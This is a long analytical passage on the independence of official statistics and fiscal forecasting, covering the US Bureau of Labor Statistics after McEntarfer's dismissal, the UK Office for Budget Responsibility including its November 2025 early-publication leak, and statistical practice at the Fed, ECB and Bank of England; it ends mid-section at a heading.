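At 8:20pm on Thursday 8 January 2026, President Donald Trump broke the embargo by posting a chart of changes in employment since January 2025. The totals matched the report that the bureau published the next morning, according to CBS News' *Trump posted some U.S. jobs data before its official release on Friday*. The chart showed a private-sector gain of 654,000 jobs, which included December hiring and unpublished revisions to earlier months.

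Trump told reporters, "When people give me things, I post them." The White House said it was reviewing its procedures. Erica Groshen, who led the bureau from 2013 to 2017, said that early disclosure can in theory bring fines or even jail, but that past offenders had usually been treated leniently. In June 2018, Trump had also hinted at a jobs report before its release, without giving figures (Peterson and Leonhardt, 2026, *Trump Shares Partial Jobs Data on Social Media Before Key Employment Report*).

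The January post gave Trump's followers market-sensitive information about 12 hours before everyone else, though it did not change any figure or delay the report. This was possible because the embargo relied on the discretion of the people who received the figures. A confidentiality agreement is a weak safeguard when the officials who sign it then brief a president who is willing to publish what they tell him. The British solution is more robust because it does not give politicians the figures early.

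### The dismissal of Erika McEntarfer

The bureau's report of 1 August 2025 showed weak job growth in July and lowered the estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and accused her of manipulating the report. He offered no evidence, as Mutikani (2026) reported in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*.

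William Beach, who had led the bureau during Trump's first term, called the firing groundless. Private economists worried whether they could still trust the bureau's data. UNECE's model law would not have allowed the dismissal, because its grounds for ending a chief statistician's term early do not include an unwelcome figure.

Revisions of this kind happen mainly because some businesses' answers arrive after the first estimate, and fewer businesses now answer in time. Decker calculated that the average revision between the first and third estimates was 0.065% of private employment in 2020–2025, up from 0.028% in 2015–2019. In 2025 it was 0.059%, or roughly 80,000 jobs. More than 90% of that came from the underlying survey data, and the rest came from new seasonal adjustments.

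Trump was right about the direction of the errors, since the bureau's early estimates had tended to be too high in recent years. A photograph in California Insider's *US Job Growth Weaker Than First Reported* shows him in the Oval Office on 7 August 2025, holding a poster on which he accused the bureau of overestimating job growth under President Joe Biden by nearly 1.5 million.

But the estimates were also too high after Trump took office. The bureau later used tax records and new forecasts to cut 403,000 jobs from its estimate for 2025, nearly all of which fell in Trump's second term. Staff who wanted to embarrass the president would hardly have published figures that made job growth look three times as strong as it was. Problems with survey responses explain consistent overestimates under both presidents much better than political manipulation does.

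Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of the bureau, but withdrew the nomination after some Republicans objected. William Wiatrowski, a longtime deputy commissioner, ran the bureau in the meantime. On 7 August 2026, the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto in a 51–47 vote on a group of nominees. Matsumoto had joined the bureau as an economist in 2015 and was on leave at the White House Council of Economic Advisers when Trump picked him. Groshen welcomed the choice of an insider with no record of political publications.

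Hours before the vote, the bureau had published its largest downward revisions since those that led to McEntarfer's dismissal. The bureau continued to report bad news under Matsumoto. On 4 December 2026, it reported that employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The bureau also lowered its figures for September and October by a total of 78,000.

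### Were the figures altered?

Mutikani found no evidence of manipulation before the dismissal or in the year after it. The bureau has published job losses, which is some reassurance, but a manipulator could publish small losses to hide larger ones. The tax records provide a better test, because if officials had inflated the monthly figures for long, the gap between the published level of employment and the count from tax records would have grown.

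The next comparison covers April 2025 to March 2026, which includes the dismissal. In *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National) Summary* (2026), the bureau estimated that its March 2026 figure was only 79,000 jobs too high, or 0.1%. The final revision is due in February 2027.

This makes a large and lasting distortion unlikely, but the test has limits. The gap is small partly because the bureau had already lowered its estimates for 2025 in February 2026. A yearly comparison would also miss a scheme that moved jobs between months, for example to improve the last report before an election. The bureau itself compiles the national count from the tax records, but falsifying that count unnoticed would be hard because the states hold the original filings.

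### Trust, response rates and resources

It is harder to tell how far the dismissal damaged trust. The clearest evidence is that some economists who use the data became warier, but this doesn't show what the businesses and households in the surveys thought.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics needs businesses to trust it because its payroll survey is voluntary in most states. If businesses see the bureau as political, fewer may respond, which would lead to larger revisions and give politicians more reason to accuse it of manipulation. METR could face similar suspicion when it revises its AI measurements, but it doesn't need responses from thousands of businesses to produce new ones.

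Decker describes a marked decline in the share of sampled businesses that answer the payroll survey, and the bureau has struggled to persuade new ones to join. This decline began well before the dismissal in August 2025, so the dismissal cannot be its main cause. The household survey's response rate was 64.3% in January 2026, but winter storms lowered it that month, so it is also poor evidence that the dismissal affected trust.

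The bureau's loss of staff and money has done more visible harm. Many experienced economists and statisticians left during the federal layoffs and resignations of 2025, and an estimated third or more of senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026. The bureau reduced the sample of prices it uses for its inflation figures and stopped publishing about 350 indexes of producer prices. A 43-day government shutdown prevented it from collecting the household data for October 2025, so despite the directive's fixed release dates, it published no unemployment rate for that month, the first such gap in its history.

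Before McEntarfer's dismissal, the government had also disbanded the outside committees that advised the bureau on its methods. Matsumoto promised senators that career staff would approve any change to data or methods, and that the bureau would announce it in advance along with the supporting research. This safeguard relies heavily on the independence of the career staff. The administration plans to remove job protections from an estimated 50,000 federal employees, most of them career officials who work on policy. Groshen fears that these will include statisticians, who could then lose their jobs as easily as McEntarfer did.

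## The UK Office for Budget Responsibility

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) publishes five-year forecasts of the UK economy and the government's finances twice a year. It produces almost none of the data it needs. The Office for National Statistics measures output, prices and government borrowing, the tax authority counts tax receipts, and the OBR takes the expected paths of interest rates and energy prices from financial markets. It also has to check its forecasts against figures that other organisations publish.

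The OBR is only partly separate from the government whose finances it forecasts. Civil servants run hundreds of the models behind its forecasts, the Treasury funds it, and the Chancellor, who heads the Treasury, sees each forecast weeks before the public does.

### Legal duties, leadership and money

The government set up the OBR in 2010, and the Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011 gave it a legal duty to examine and report on the sustainability of the public finances. According to the OBR's *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026), the government's Charter for Budget Responsibility of February 2026 requires the OBR to produce at least two forecasts a year. The OBR must also report each year on the accuracy of its past forecasts, on risks to the public finances, and on whether the government is likely to meet its fiscal targets.

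The government uses these as its official forecasts for the Budget, its annual statement of tax and spending plans. The OBR checks what each new policy would cost, but is not allowed to examine alternatives or comment on a policy's merits. The UN handbook similarly advises leaving conclusions about policy to people outside the statistical system.

The three members of the Budget Responsibility Committee are responsible for the forecasts. The Chancellor chooses the chair, but the appointment needs the consent of the House of Commons Treasury Committee, a cross-party group of MPs (HM Treasury, 2026). The MPs hold a hearing first. In July 2025 they consented to a second term for the chair, Richard Hughes, and said they were satisfied with his competence and personal independence, according to the OBR's *Richard Hughes reappointment confirmed by Commons Treasury Committee* (2025).

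Non-executive members keep the OBR's work under review. They must also appoint an outside reviewer at least once every five years, as the Treasury minister Lucy Rigby told Parliament in *Office for Budget Responsibility* (2025).

The OBR's budget is £6.37 million a year until 2027–28, and it comes out of the Treasury's budget. The Treasury also supplies its computer network, payroll and accounting. A multi-year settlement makes it harder for a Chancellor to punish an unwelcome forecast with a quick cut, but the Treasury will also decide the next settlement. The Resolution Foundation's *The OBR 15 years on* proposes setting the OBR's budget separately from the Treasury's.

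### Borrowed models

A forecast of government borrowing has to cover every tax and every kind of spending. Tom Josephs, a member of the Budget Responsibility Committee, told MPs in the Treasury Committee's *Budget 2025* (2025) that HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), which collects taxes, and analysts in other departments run hundreds of models for the OBR. A memorandum of understanding sets out how the OBR, the Treasury, HMRC and the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, work together.

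The OBR first forecasts the economy, including wages, prices, unemployment and interest rates. It sends those numbers to the departments, which use them to forecast each tax and benefit. OBR staff question the results and ask for changes, and the departments run their models again.

The OBR relies on departments' detailed knowledge of their own taxes and benefits, which it could hardly duplicate on a £6 million budget. Officials in those departments answer to ministers and could supply numbers that make the government look good. The OBR makes the final decision on every number, but it can only challenge what it understands. After its October 2026 forecast, it stated that it had received all the information it asked for and had come under no pressure to change its conclusions. This is the OBR's own account, but it also publishes a log of its contacts with ministers and their advisers that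 outsiders can check.

### What the Treasury sees before a Budget

Each forecast has two stages. The "pre-measures" forecast assumes that the government sticks to the policies it has already announced. The Chancellor then decides on new policies, and the OBR adds their effects. The foreword to the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) gives the dates of the steps before the Budget of 28 October 2026.

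| Date (2026) | From the Treasury to the OBR | From the OBR to the Treasury |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July | | Early assessment for a new Chancellor |
| 18 September | | Complete pre-measures forecast |
| 25 September | Draft package of policies | |
| 2 October | | First estimate of the package's effects |
| 9 October | Final policies that could affect the economy | |
| 16 October | | Final economic forecast |
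| 20 October | Last tax and spending decisions | Near-final forecast of the public finances |
| 22 October | | Final forecast and near-final draft of the report |
| 26 October | | Full report |

The Chancellor had the pre-measures forecast 40 days before publication. In 2017 the ONS stopped giving ministers its figures before releasing them, but the OBR could not easily do the same. Its final forecast depends on the Chancellor's decisions, and the Chancellor needs a forecast to make them.

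The OBR limits bargaining by fixing some inputs early. Its economic forecast for October used market prices averaged over the ten working days to 19 August, so nobody could wait for a day when interest rates were low. This also means the forecast is already out of date when it appears. Oil and gas prices for future delivery had risen further by the time the OBR finished its report.

The deadlines also depend on the government's cooperation. Ministers changed two policies after the economic forecast had closed, and another too late for the OBR to certify its cost. The OBR used the government's estimate for that policy and said so in the foreword.

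Small changes in these forecasts can have large political consequences. The government's main target is for tax and other receipts to cover day-to-day spending in 2029–30. In October 2026 the OBR forecast that the government would meet the target with £15 billion to spare, a margin known as headroom. By the end of the forecast period, receipts and spending will each exceed £1.5 trillion a year, so a 1% error in either could eliminate that headroom.

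This makes early information valuable. In November 2025, government bond prices moved sharply on reports that the OBR's forecast had improved. David Miles, another member of the Budget Responsibility Committee, told the Treasury Committee that there had been no such news. The OBR had sent the Treasury its final pre-measures forecast on 31 October, which showed headroom of about £4 billion, slightly better than in earlier rounds. The Treasury had known that figure for two weeks when prices moved, while investors relied on leaks and guesses.

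After the Budget, the OBR published the results of the earlier rounds to correct the record, with the Treasury's agreement. In 2026 the Treasury asked to see only one complete pre-measures round. That means there is less to leak, but investors still know less than the Treasury. The Resolution Foundation has proposed publishing the pre-measures forecast before the Budget so that everyone has it. The Chancellor would then have to choose policies while the public debated the forecast, which may be why governments have preferred to keep it private.

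### When the data change after the forecast

The OBR's forecasts can look better or worse because the ONS has changed its figures for the past. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) contains a striking case. In March 2023, the OBR forecast government receipts for 2024–25. The forecast turned out to be £35 billion too low in cash, but too high as a share of GDP:

forecast: £1,104 billion, or 41.4% of GDP

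outcome: £1,139 billion, or 38.8% of GDP

Both can be true because GDP was about 10% larger than the OBR had expected. Forecasting error accounts for roughly four of those ten percentage points. Prices rose faster than the OBR predicted, so GDP in cash terms grew by 11.2% over two years instead of 6.6%. Most of the rest came from ONS revisions to its estimates for earlier years. The ONS found that the economy had recovered from the pandemic faster than first estimated, and later improved its measures of research spending and of large drug companies.

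These revisions made the public finances look better without bringing in any extra tax. The OBR had forecast borrowing of £85 billion, or 3.2% of the GDP it expected. The same £85 billion is only 2.9% of GDP as the ONS now measures it. Public debt was 93.2% of GDP, compared with the OBR's forecast of 102.4%, even though the government owed £22 billion more in cash than forecast. A government with a target for debt as a share of GDP could therefore move closer to it because statisticians had improved their data on drug companies. Critics had little reason to suspect these revisions, because the ONS had no debt forecast of its own to defend.

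Classification decisions can have similar effects. An accounting change after March 2024 moved the Scottish Government's grant of about £45 billion from one category of UK spending to another. The change explains more than half of a £74 billion error in the OBR's forecast of departments' budgets, but it did not affect total spending or borrowing.

### How the OBR grades itself

The law requires the OBR to assess its past forecasts every year. Its 2026 evaluation covers the financial year 2024–25 and, where possible, divides each error in its fiscal forecasts into four parts:

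error = new policies + economic conditions + reclassification + forecasting difference

The first part covers policies that the government announced after the forecast. The OBR does not treat these as mistakes, because it must assume that stated policy continues, so its forecast is partly a projection. The second part is the effect of unexpected inflation, wages, interest rates and similar factors. The third part, the forecasting difference, is whatever remains, such as error from a faulty model, a poor judgement or a tax cut that cost more than the OBR had estimated.

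In March 2024, the OBR forecast that borrowing in 2024–25 would be £87 billion, but it reached £152 billion. The contributions to the gap below are in billions of pounds and come from adding up the evaluation's figures for each tax and type of spending. A plus sign means the item raised borrowing above the forecast, and rounding affects some totals.

| Cause | Through spending | Through receipts | Effect on borrowing |
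|---|---|---|---|
| New policies | +26 | −1 | +25 |
| Economic conditions | +18 | −20 | −2 |
| Reclassification | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Forecasting difference | +19 | +20 | +40 |
| Total | +64 | 0 | +65 |

The OBR attributes the gap mainly to persistent inflation, higher interest rates and new spending decisions, but the sums suggest that forecasting mattered more. The largest part of the gap, about £40 billion, is the forecasting difference, for which the OBR and the departments' models are most responsible. Unexpected economic conditions hardly affected borrowing, because higher wages and prices raised tax revenue by about as much as they raised spending.

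The table also shows that an accurate total can hide large errors. The OBR's forecast of receipts was almost exactly right only because two errors of about £20 billion cancelled out. Wages and other economic conditions raised receipts more than expected, while the models for company tax and income tax would have predicted too much revenue even if the economic forecast had been correct.

The split is only approximate. For some taxes the OBR has no detailed estimate of the economy's effect and assumes that receipts grow 1.1 times as fast as GDP in cash terms. The formula also doesn't separate errors caused by data revisions from errors of judgement. The OBR compares its forecasts with the latest figures and discusses revisions in the text. It admits, for example, that ONS revisions to business investment make it hard to tell which of its errors on growth in 2025 were genuine. The collapse of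 the Labour Force Survey has also made the OBR's employment forecasts harder to assess. An evaluation could address this by scoring each forecast against both the first published figure and the latest one.

Despite these limits, the exercise helps the OBR find faults it can fix. The OBR found that it had repeatedly underestimated revenue from the tax on insurance premiums, and that for two years running it had overestimated how much of their investment budgets departments would leave unspent. It now plans to review both forecasts.

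Self-assessment also has weaknesses, because the OBR chooses what to grade. For the five-year horizon, it evaluated a July 2020 scenario, which was not an official forecast, instead of its official March 2020 forecast. The OBR reasonably explains that it made the March forecast before it understood the pandemic, and it publishes that forecast's errors in separate tables. But the scenario also produces a more flattering headline result. It came within £36 billion of actual borrowing in 2024–25 because its underestimates of spending, by £216 billion, and receipts, by £180 billion, largely offset each other.

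The OBR also assessed a criticism of its own methods. In October 2024 the government announced a large increase in spending, and the OBR estimated that the Budget as a whole would add 0.6% to GDP in 2025–26. Critics, including the New Economics Foundation, a think tank, thought the OBR underestimated how much government spending stimulates the economy. The economy grew by 1.4% in 2025, less than the 2% the OBR had forecast, and the OBR concluded that its estimate of the Budget's effect was unlikely to have been too low.

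That conclusion is fairly weak. The OBR lists other possible causes of the disappointing growth, such as US trade policy and a shutdown at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover. These could have done enough damage that growth fell short even if the spending helped more than the OBR thought. But the growth figure came from the ONS, so critics can make their own case from the same data.

### The productivity forecast

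The OBR's most important judgement is probably how fast productivity, the amount that workers produce per hour, will grow. In November 2025, after a long review, it lowered its forecast of underlying productivity growth from 1.3% to 1.0% a year. Over five years, the lower rate would leave the economy about 1.5% smaller than the earlier rate would.

The immediate effect on the public finances was modest, because the OBR also raised its forecasts of inflation and wages, which increase tax receipts. But in October 2026 the OBR calculated that productivity growth half a percentage point lower than forecast could raise annual borrowing by £40 billion, more than twice the government's headroom. It kept its medium-term assumption and warned that even past productivity growth is uncertain. Because the OBR depends on the ONS for past productivity data, it may not know how wrong its forecasts were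 until years later.

### Does independence make forecasts less optimistic?

Ministers have a reason to prefer optimistic forecasts, because higher expected growth lets them promise more spending or lower taxes without appearing to borrow more. An independent forecaster lacks that reason but can still be too optimistic, as the OBR's record for 2024 shows.

| Forecast for 2024 | OBR | Median outside forecast | Outcome |
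|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, one year ahead | 0.8% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| GDP growth, two years ahead | 1.8% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| GDP growth, five years ahead | 1.9% | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| Borrowing, one year ahead (share of GDP) | 3.0% | 3.4% | 5.2% |
| Borrowing, two years ahead (share of GDP) | 2.9% | 2.7% | 5.2% |

The borrowing figures are for the financial year 2024–25. The OBR expected more growth than the typical outside forecaster at all three horizons. This made its forecast more accurate one year ahead, when both were too pessimistic, but less accurate at the longer horizons. One year is a small sample, and the OBR found that its forecasts of growth and borrowing over the 12 years to 2023–24 had been about as accurate as the outside average.

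Comparing the OBR with outside forecasters does not measure the effect of independence, because they do not work for ministers either. Measuring that effect would require the forecasts that the Treasury would have published, but the government has used the OBR's since 2010. Comparing the years before and after 2010 would help little, because the financial crisis, the pandemic and the energy shock of 2022 made some years far harder to forecast than others.

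International comparisons avoid that problem but have another, because countries do not set up fiscal watchdogs at random. A government that agrees to independent scrutiny may already be unusually careful with money. Or it may have set up the watchdog after a run of very poor forecasts that would probably have improved anyway.

The same difficulty affects broader claims about the benefits of watchdogs. The Resolution Foundation applied estimates from academic studies to current UK debt and concluded that institutions like the OBR save the country £37–55 billion a year in borrowing costs. The UK paid £109 billion in debt interest in 2025–26, so the estimate implies that interest would otherwise have been a third to a half higher. That seems a lot to credit to one small office, and lenders may also be offering lower rates to the kind of government that would create one. The estimate does not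 measure whether the forecasts were less biased.

### The early publication of 26 November 2025

The OBR publishes its main report when the Chancellor finishes the Budget speech. For the Budget of 26 November 2025, it reused the previous edition's file name, changing "March" to "November", so anyone who knew the old web address could guess the new one.

The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the UK's signals intelligence agency, later examined the OBR website's logs. Its report, *Early access to OBR Economic and Fiscal Outlook* (2026), records 534 failed attempts to open the Outlook file, beginning the afternoon before the Budget. An automated program almost certainly made 520 of them, trying the address every 60 to 90 seconds for hours at a time.

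At 11:30am on Budget day, a web developer began to upload documents to an area of the site that staff believed was private. At 11:35 one of the internet addresses linked to the automated requests downloaded the report. Reuters published details at 11:41, and the OBR learned of the problem from a journalist two minutes later. Staff struggled to remove the file because so many people were trying to open it. They took it offline at 12:08, 26 minutes before the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, stood up to speak, but some copies remained available until after 4pm through a service that stored them to speed up the site.

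The BBC reported that staff knew outsiders could guess the address but assumed that WordPress, the software behind the site, would block them. An add-on called Download Monitor was meant to control access to files, but someone had set it to let visitors read documents in their browsers, which exposed each file's true address. The folder that held the files was also open to anyone.

Hughes apologised to MPs the same day and asked the OBR's non-executive members to investigate. They reported on 1 December that this was the worst failure in the OBR's history and that its leadership over the years was ultimately responsible, according to a government statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025). Hughes resigned that day.

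The first investigation had only partial records and found 43 downloads. The NCSC found at least 24,701. It agreed that there was no sign of a hostile attack or of help from inside the OBR, but found that the same weakness had let people open the March 2025 report 16 times before the Chancellor finished speaking, where the first investigation had found one case. The website's host had kept no records from before then, so nobody knows whether earlier forecasts leaked in the same way.

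Hughes left, taking responsibility for a failure that an inquiry had documented, whereas Erika McEntarfer was dismissed from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics after it published an unwelcome figure. A release calendar and strict lists of authorised readers had not stopped people from opening the report early by guessing its file name. An organisation that publishes sensitive figures needs to test the security of its website as well as its release rules.

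### New release arrangements and leadership

The OBR's founders thought a separate website would help to secure and demonstrate its independence, but the small office proved unable to protect the site. The NCSC recommended moving market-sensitive reports to GOV.UK, the government's central website, which has built-in tools for timed publication. In March 2026, the Treasury published the OBR's forecast there on the OBR's behalf.

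The OBR thus became more secure by relying more on the department whose finances it assesses. This reliance need not be permanent, because individual bodies can manage their own sections of GOV.UK. For now the OBR uses both sites, according to its *Response to the November 2025 Economic and fiscal outlook publication error* (2026). Ross Martin's *Budget leak bigger than thought says NSCS*, a summary on a tax website, reports that the Treasury also planned tighter controls on Budget documents within government, including lists of named readers, limits on printing and downloading, and records of who opens each file.

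Miles and Josephs ran the OBR jointly until a new chair arrived. The Chancellor nominated Jonathan Haskel, an economist at Imperial College London, in June 2026, and the Treasury Committee later confirmed the appointment. Haskel has experience with both data and forecasts, having served on the board of the UK Statistics Authority and on the Bank of England committee that sets interest rates, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor Announces Jonathan Haskel as Preferred Chair*. He presented the October 2026 forecast.

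The Treasury Committee opened an inquiry into the OBR soon after Hughes resigned. The OBR had already faced criticism of its forecasts and its supposed power over policy, according to the committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026). The MPs rejected fundamental changes to the OBR's role or independence. In *Don’t shoot the messenger* (2026), a summary of their conclusions, they warned politicians not to blame the forecaster for difficult decisions about tax and spending.

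The MPs asked for an additional ten-year forecast, which could show the benefits of investments that take longer than five years to pay off. Witnesses had warned that forecasts become less certain further ahead, and the MPs wanted the government's fiscal targets to depend only on the existing five-year forecast.

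## Central banks that compile statistics and forecast with them

The Office for Budget Responsibility relies on other organisations for nearly all its data, but central banks are less dependent. They forecast the economy to set interest rates, and many also compile statistics, mostly on money, lending and banks. In the banks that do both, the statisticians and forecasters answer to the same governor.

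Central banks differ in how closely their statisticians and forecasters work together. At the US Federal Reserve, a single research division compiles an index of industrial output and prepares the staff's economic forecast. The European Central Bank and the Bank of England have separate statistics departments with written rules on independence.

### How the Federal Reserve measures industrial output

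The Federal Reserve has compiled monthly production indexes since 1922, according to its *History of the Industrial Production Index*. Today's index covers manufacturing, mining, and electric and gas utilities, and expresses their output as a percentage of its 2017 level. The Fed's *Industrial Production Methodology* describes how staff build the index from 296 series.

Slightly more than half of the index, by weight, comes from data on physical products, such as tons of cement or barrels of fuel oil. Counting works badly for complex goods like machinery and submarines. For most of these, the Fed multiplies production workers' hours, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics collects, by an estimate of output per hour.

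The Fed weights each series by value added, which is roughly the value of an industry's output minus the cost of its materials. Without this step, the index would count the same steel once at the mill and again in a finished car. Because the weights change every month, staff calculate total growth with both the old and new weights and take the geometric mean:

growth ratio = √(ratio with last month's weights × ratio with this month's weights)

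If the two ratios are 1.010 and 1.012, the result is 1.011, or growth of 1.1%.

The Fed publishes its first estimate of the industrial production index about 15 days after the month ends. By then it has the data on hours worked but only about half of the data on physical products, so it estimates about a quarter of the index. For a missing series, staff start from the change in hours worked and add the recent trend in productivity. They may then adjust the result for a strike, a storm or industry news. They also sometimes override early figures that look implausible. The Fed can revise each month's figure in the next five months, and its annual revisions add more complete sources, such as the Economic Census.

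A forecast could influence the index through these judgements. Staff who expect strong growth might choose a higher productivity trend for the missing industries. If that added 0.4 percentage points to growth in a quarter of the index, total growth would rise by 0.1 points. That would be hard to notice, because revisions between the first and fourth estimates change the monthly growth rate by an average of 0.24 points.

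### Who sees the index before publication

According to the Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2026), a report to the Office of Management and Budget, only a fixed group within the Industrial Output Section can open the data files once staff begin compiling a month's figures.

More people see the results before publication. The research division's officers, the Fed's chair and a few others may receive interim reports. The division's senior staff get a briefing on the final figures, usually the day before release, and economists on the White House Council of Economic Advisers receive encrypted tables that afternoon. The Federal Reserve's *Summary of Monthly Procedures* says the division's senior staff also review the results and approve the press release.

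The limit on file access therefore stops most of the division from changing the data, but its managers can still question the figures before anyone outside sees them. Their questions could catch errors, but could also make the checking lopsided if they question only the surprising figures. A public record of what staff changed after the senior review would help outsiders tell which had happened.

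The Fed publishes a release schedule but needs other agencies' data to meet it. After the 2025 government shutdown, the release due on 17 October came out on 3 December.

### Do the revisions show bias?

For the years 1994 to 2022, fuller data lowered the index's annual growth rate by 0.4 percentage points on average. The average size of the revisions, whether up or down, was 0.9 points. The Federal Reserve's description of the earlier figures as "essentially unbiased" is a little generous. If the revisions were independent from year to year, chance alone would produce a 29-year average as far from zero as 0.4 points only about one time in 20.

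Early figures can be slightly too high on average without having been skewed towards a forecast. Outsiders could test whether they were skewed, because the Fed publishes the index's revision history back to 1972 and releases its staff forecasts after about five years.

The result would need careful interpretation because an organisation could have two habits whose effects on revisions cancel out. Lopsided searches for missing data would make revisions move towards the forecast. But if staff had filled gaps with their own expectations, revisions would tend to move away from the forecast as real data replaced the guesses.

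### The European commitment on statistics

The ECB and the national central banks of the EU form the European System of Central Banks (ESCB). Its members collect the statistics they need for monetary policy and financial stability, while statistical offices compile the figures on inflation, GDP and government deficits. At the ECB, a statistics directorate collects the bank's statistics, and economists elsewhere in the bank lead the economic projections.

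The ECB's *Public commitment on European Statistics by the ESCB* sets out 15 principles for central bank statisticians. The first, professional independence, covers both the EU treaty's ban on political interference in the central banks' work and scientific independence. Scientific independence means that only statistical considerations may determine sources, methods and the timing and content of releases. It matters more for forecasts than the treaty ban does, because it should also protect statisticians from the bank's own economists.

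Other rules, such as advance notice of release dates and new methods, match those for statistical offices. Central banks must also issue statistics separately from policy statements and regularly analyse revisions to their statistics. They may let some people see figures early, but must limit this access and disclose it publicly.

The ECB describes the commitment as equivalent to the code that EU statistical offices follow, and *Central bank statistics as part of official statistics* calls the principles of the two almost identical. The commitment is weaker on enforcement because it does not name an outside body to check compliance, though an ECB statistician under pressure from a forecaster could still cite a principle. The ECB's decision-making bodies must publish a report at least once a year on how the system protects confidential data, but this is self-reporting and covers only one of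 the 15 principles.

### The Bank of England's own code

The Bank of England has had a statistical code since the mid-1990s, when government statisticians published theirs (Turnbull, 1995, *A code of practice for Bank of England statistics*). The Bank's *Statistical Code of Practice* (2013) lets the head of the statistics division authorise its releases "without reference to user areas within the Bank". Those areas include the economists who forecast for the Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates.

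The same code gives these economists priority as users. Some receive data as soon as the statisticians think the figures give a reliable picture, and others see finished releases up to one working day early. The head of statistics must authorise this access. Statisticians also help the economists interpret the data and attend their presentations to the committee. The code also allows new statistics to go to users inside the Bank for quality checks before publication, which is one of the main benefits of having forecasters nearby.

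The Bank of England's statistics do not count as official statistics under the 2007 Act, so the UK Statistics Authority does not oversee them. The Bank argues that the Authority's full requirements could conflict with its independence in setting interest rates. The Bank follows the Authority's code where it thinks this is practical and explains any departures.

The Authority's code at the time required "full and frank commentary" with each release, but the Bank's statisticians publish only short notes, because readers might see small differences in wording as disagreement with the Bank's wider economic assessment. They also normally leave it to the press office or an executive director to challenge misinterpretations in public. This keeps the Bank's message consistent, but outsiders are unlikely to find out if its statisticians think the data point away from the forecast.

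In 2013 a single executive director was responsible for both monetary analysis and statistics, so the separation did not extend to the top of the Bank. By 2026 the chief economist's title included monetary analysis and research but not statistics.

### Georgiou's case for moving statisticians out

Andreas Georgiou, a former head of Greece's statistical authority, thinks that statisticians should not work inside policy-making bodies at all. His paper *Extracting Statistical Offices from Policy Making Bodies to Buttress Official Statistical Production* (2017) distinguishes two risks. "Pressure risk" includes direct demands on statisticians and self-censorship by those who guess what their superiors want. "Political attack risk" is the danger that opponents will accuse statisticians of giving in to pressure, whether or not they did.

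In this account, both risks grow when the policy body controls the statisticians' budget, staff and promotions. Managers could delay a release until after a bond sale, or force out a statistician by withholding information and resources. Someone could also change a figure on its way to the national statistics office. Georgiou writes that each of these has happened at least once, but does not name the countries or estimate how often.

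At a central bank that publishes a forecast, self-censorship by statisticians is a more likely problem than explicit requests to change a number. A statistician who knows the forecast and reports to the person who approved it may favor figures that fit it without being asked.

Supporters of the present arrangement argue that statisticians inside a policy body have better access to decision-makers, expert colleagues and administrative records. Georgiou replies that laws can guarantee access to people and records, that a statistical office can hire its own experts, and that formal consultation can keep it informed about what policymakers need. Georgiou also rejects the argument that some countries don't need formal independence because they have a long tradition of leaving statisticians alone, and compares it to arguing that a kingdom doesn't need independent courts because its king has always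 judged fairly.

Georgiou concludes that the disadvantages of keeping statisticians inside a central bank exceed any benefits, but measures neither. The argument is more convincing about the risks of keeping them there. Statisticians outside the bank could have a legal right to a dataset and still may miss the informal conversations in which they would learn what is wrong with it.

### What happened in Greece

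Georgiou led the Hellenic Statistical Authority from 2010 to 2015, during Greece's debt crisis. Prosecutors accused him of inflating the 2009 budget deficit, although Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, had accepted the figures. Courts cleared him of that charge, but in 2017 an appeals court convicted him of breach of duty for sending the figures to Eurostat without the approval of the authority's board. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Greece had violated his right to a fair trial.

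Other statisticians saw a threat to their profession. In a 2015 joint statement on Greece, members of the European Statistical System, the network of EU statistical authorities, called professional independence an absolute precondition for credible statistics.

The Greek case is stronger evidence for Georgiou's warning about political attacks than for moving statisticians out of policy bodies. The Greek authority was already legally independent and separate from the finance ministry, but this did not protect its head. Georgiou accepts that separation only lowers the risk, and *The production of official statistics needs to be a separate branch* proposes giving statistics a constitutional position like that of the courts.

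### The reply from central banks

Georgiou's 2017 paper concerns policy-making bodies in general and does not discuss central banks. One good reply to it is that central banks are independent of ministers, so a finance minister cannot, for example, order the ECB to delay a release. This independence removes much of the outside pressure that Georgiou describes, but not pressure from a governor or chief economist, who may care more about the forecast than any minister does.

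The second reply is that central banks do not compile the figures by which the public mainly judges them. Georgiou's main objection is that a policy body should not produce the statistics that measure its own performance. The Bank of England's main job is to keep inflation at 2%, but the Office for National Statistics measures it. The Fed similarly relies on other agencies for inflation and unemployment figures. The objection applies more to data on banks and lending, which can reflect on a central bank's work as a regulator.

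Central banks also have a practical reason to collect data themselves. The Bank of England needs totals for monetary policy and data on individual firms for financial supervision, and it often gets both from the same reports. If a separate office collected the data and kept firms' answers confidential, banks might have to report the same information twice.

### Bernanke's review of forecasting at the Bank of England

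In 2023 the Bank of England's board asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting after inflation had risen far above its predictions. *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) found that the Bank had done about as badly as other forecasters. From mid-2021 to late 2023, its typical error on inflation a year ahead was 4.60 percentage points, compared with 4.67 for the average outside forecast.

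The most serious problem was the Bank's software. Forecasters used a commercial database with several million series, which was comprehensive and usually up to date. But the software for using it was badly outdated, and finding a series or drawing a chart could take several extra steps and a separate program. Staff also often had to copy results from one model to another by hand.

Bernanke recommended modernising the data software quickly and suggested hiring a few data specialists to work alongside the economists. Forecasters evidently lacked easy access to data even though the Bank had its own statistics division. The review's remedy was closer cooperation, but its task was to improve forecasts, not to test whether the Bank's statistics were biased.

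Bernanke also criticised the habit of building each forecast by slightly adjusting the last one. This habit, together with judgements that hid weaknesses in the models, could make the Bank slower to recognise that the economy had changed.

### What the Bank has changed

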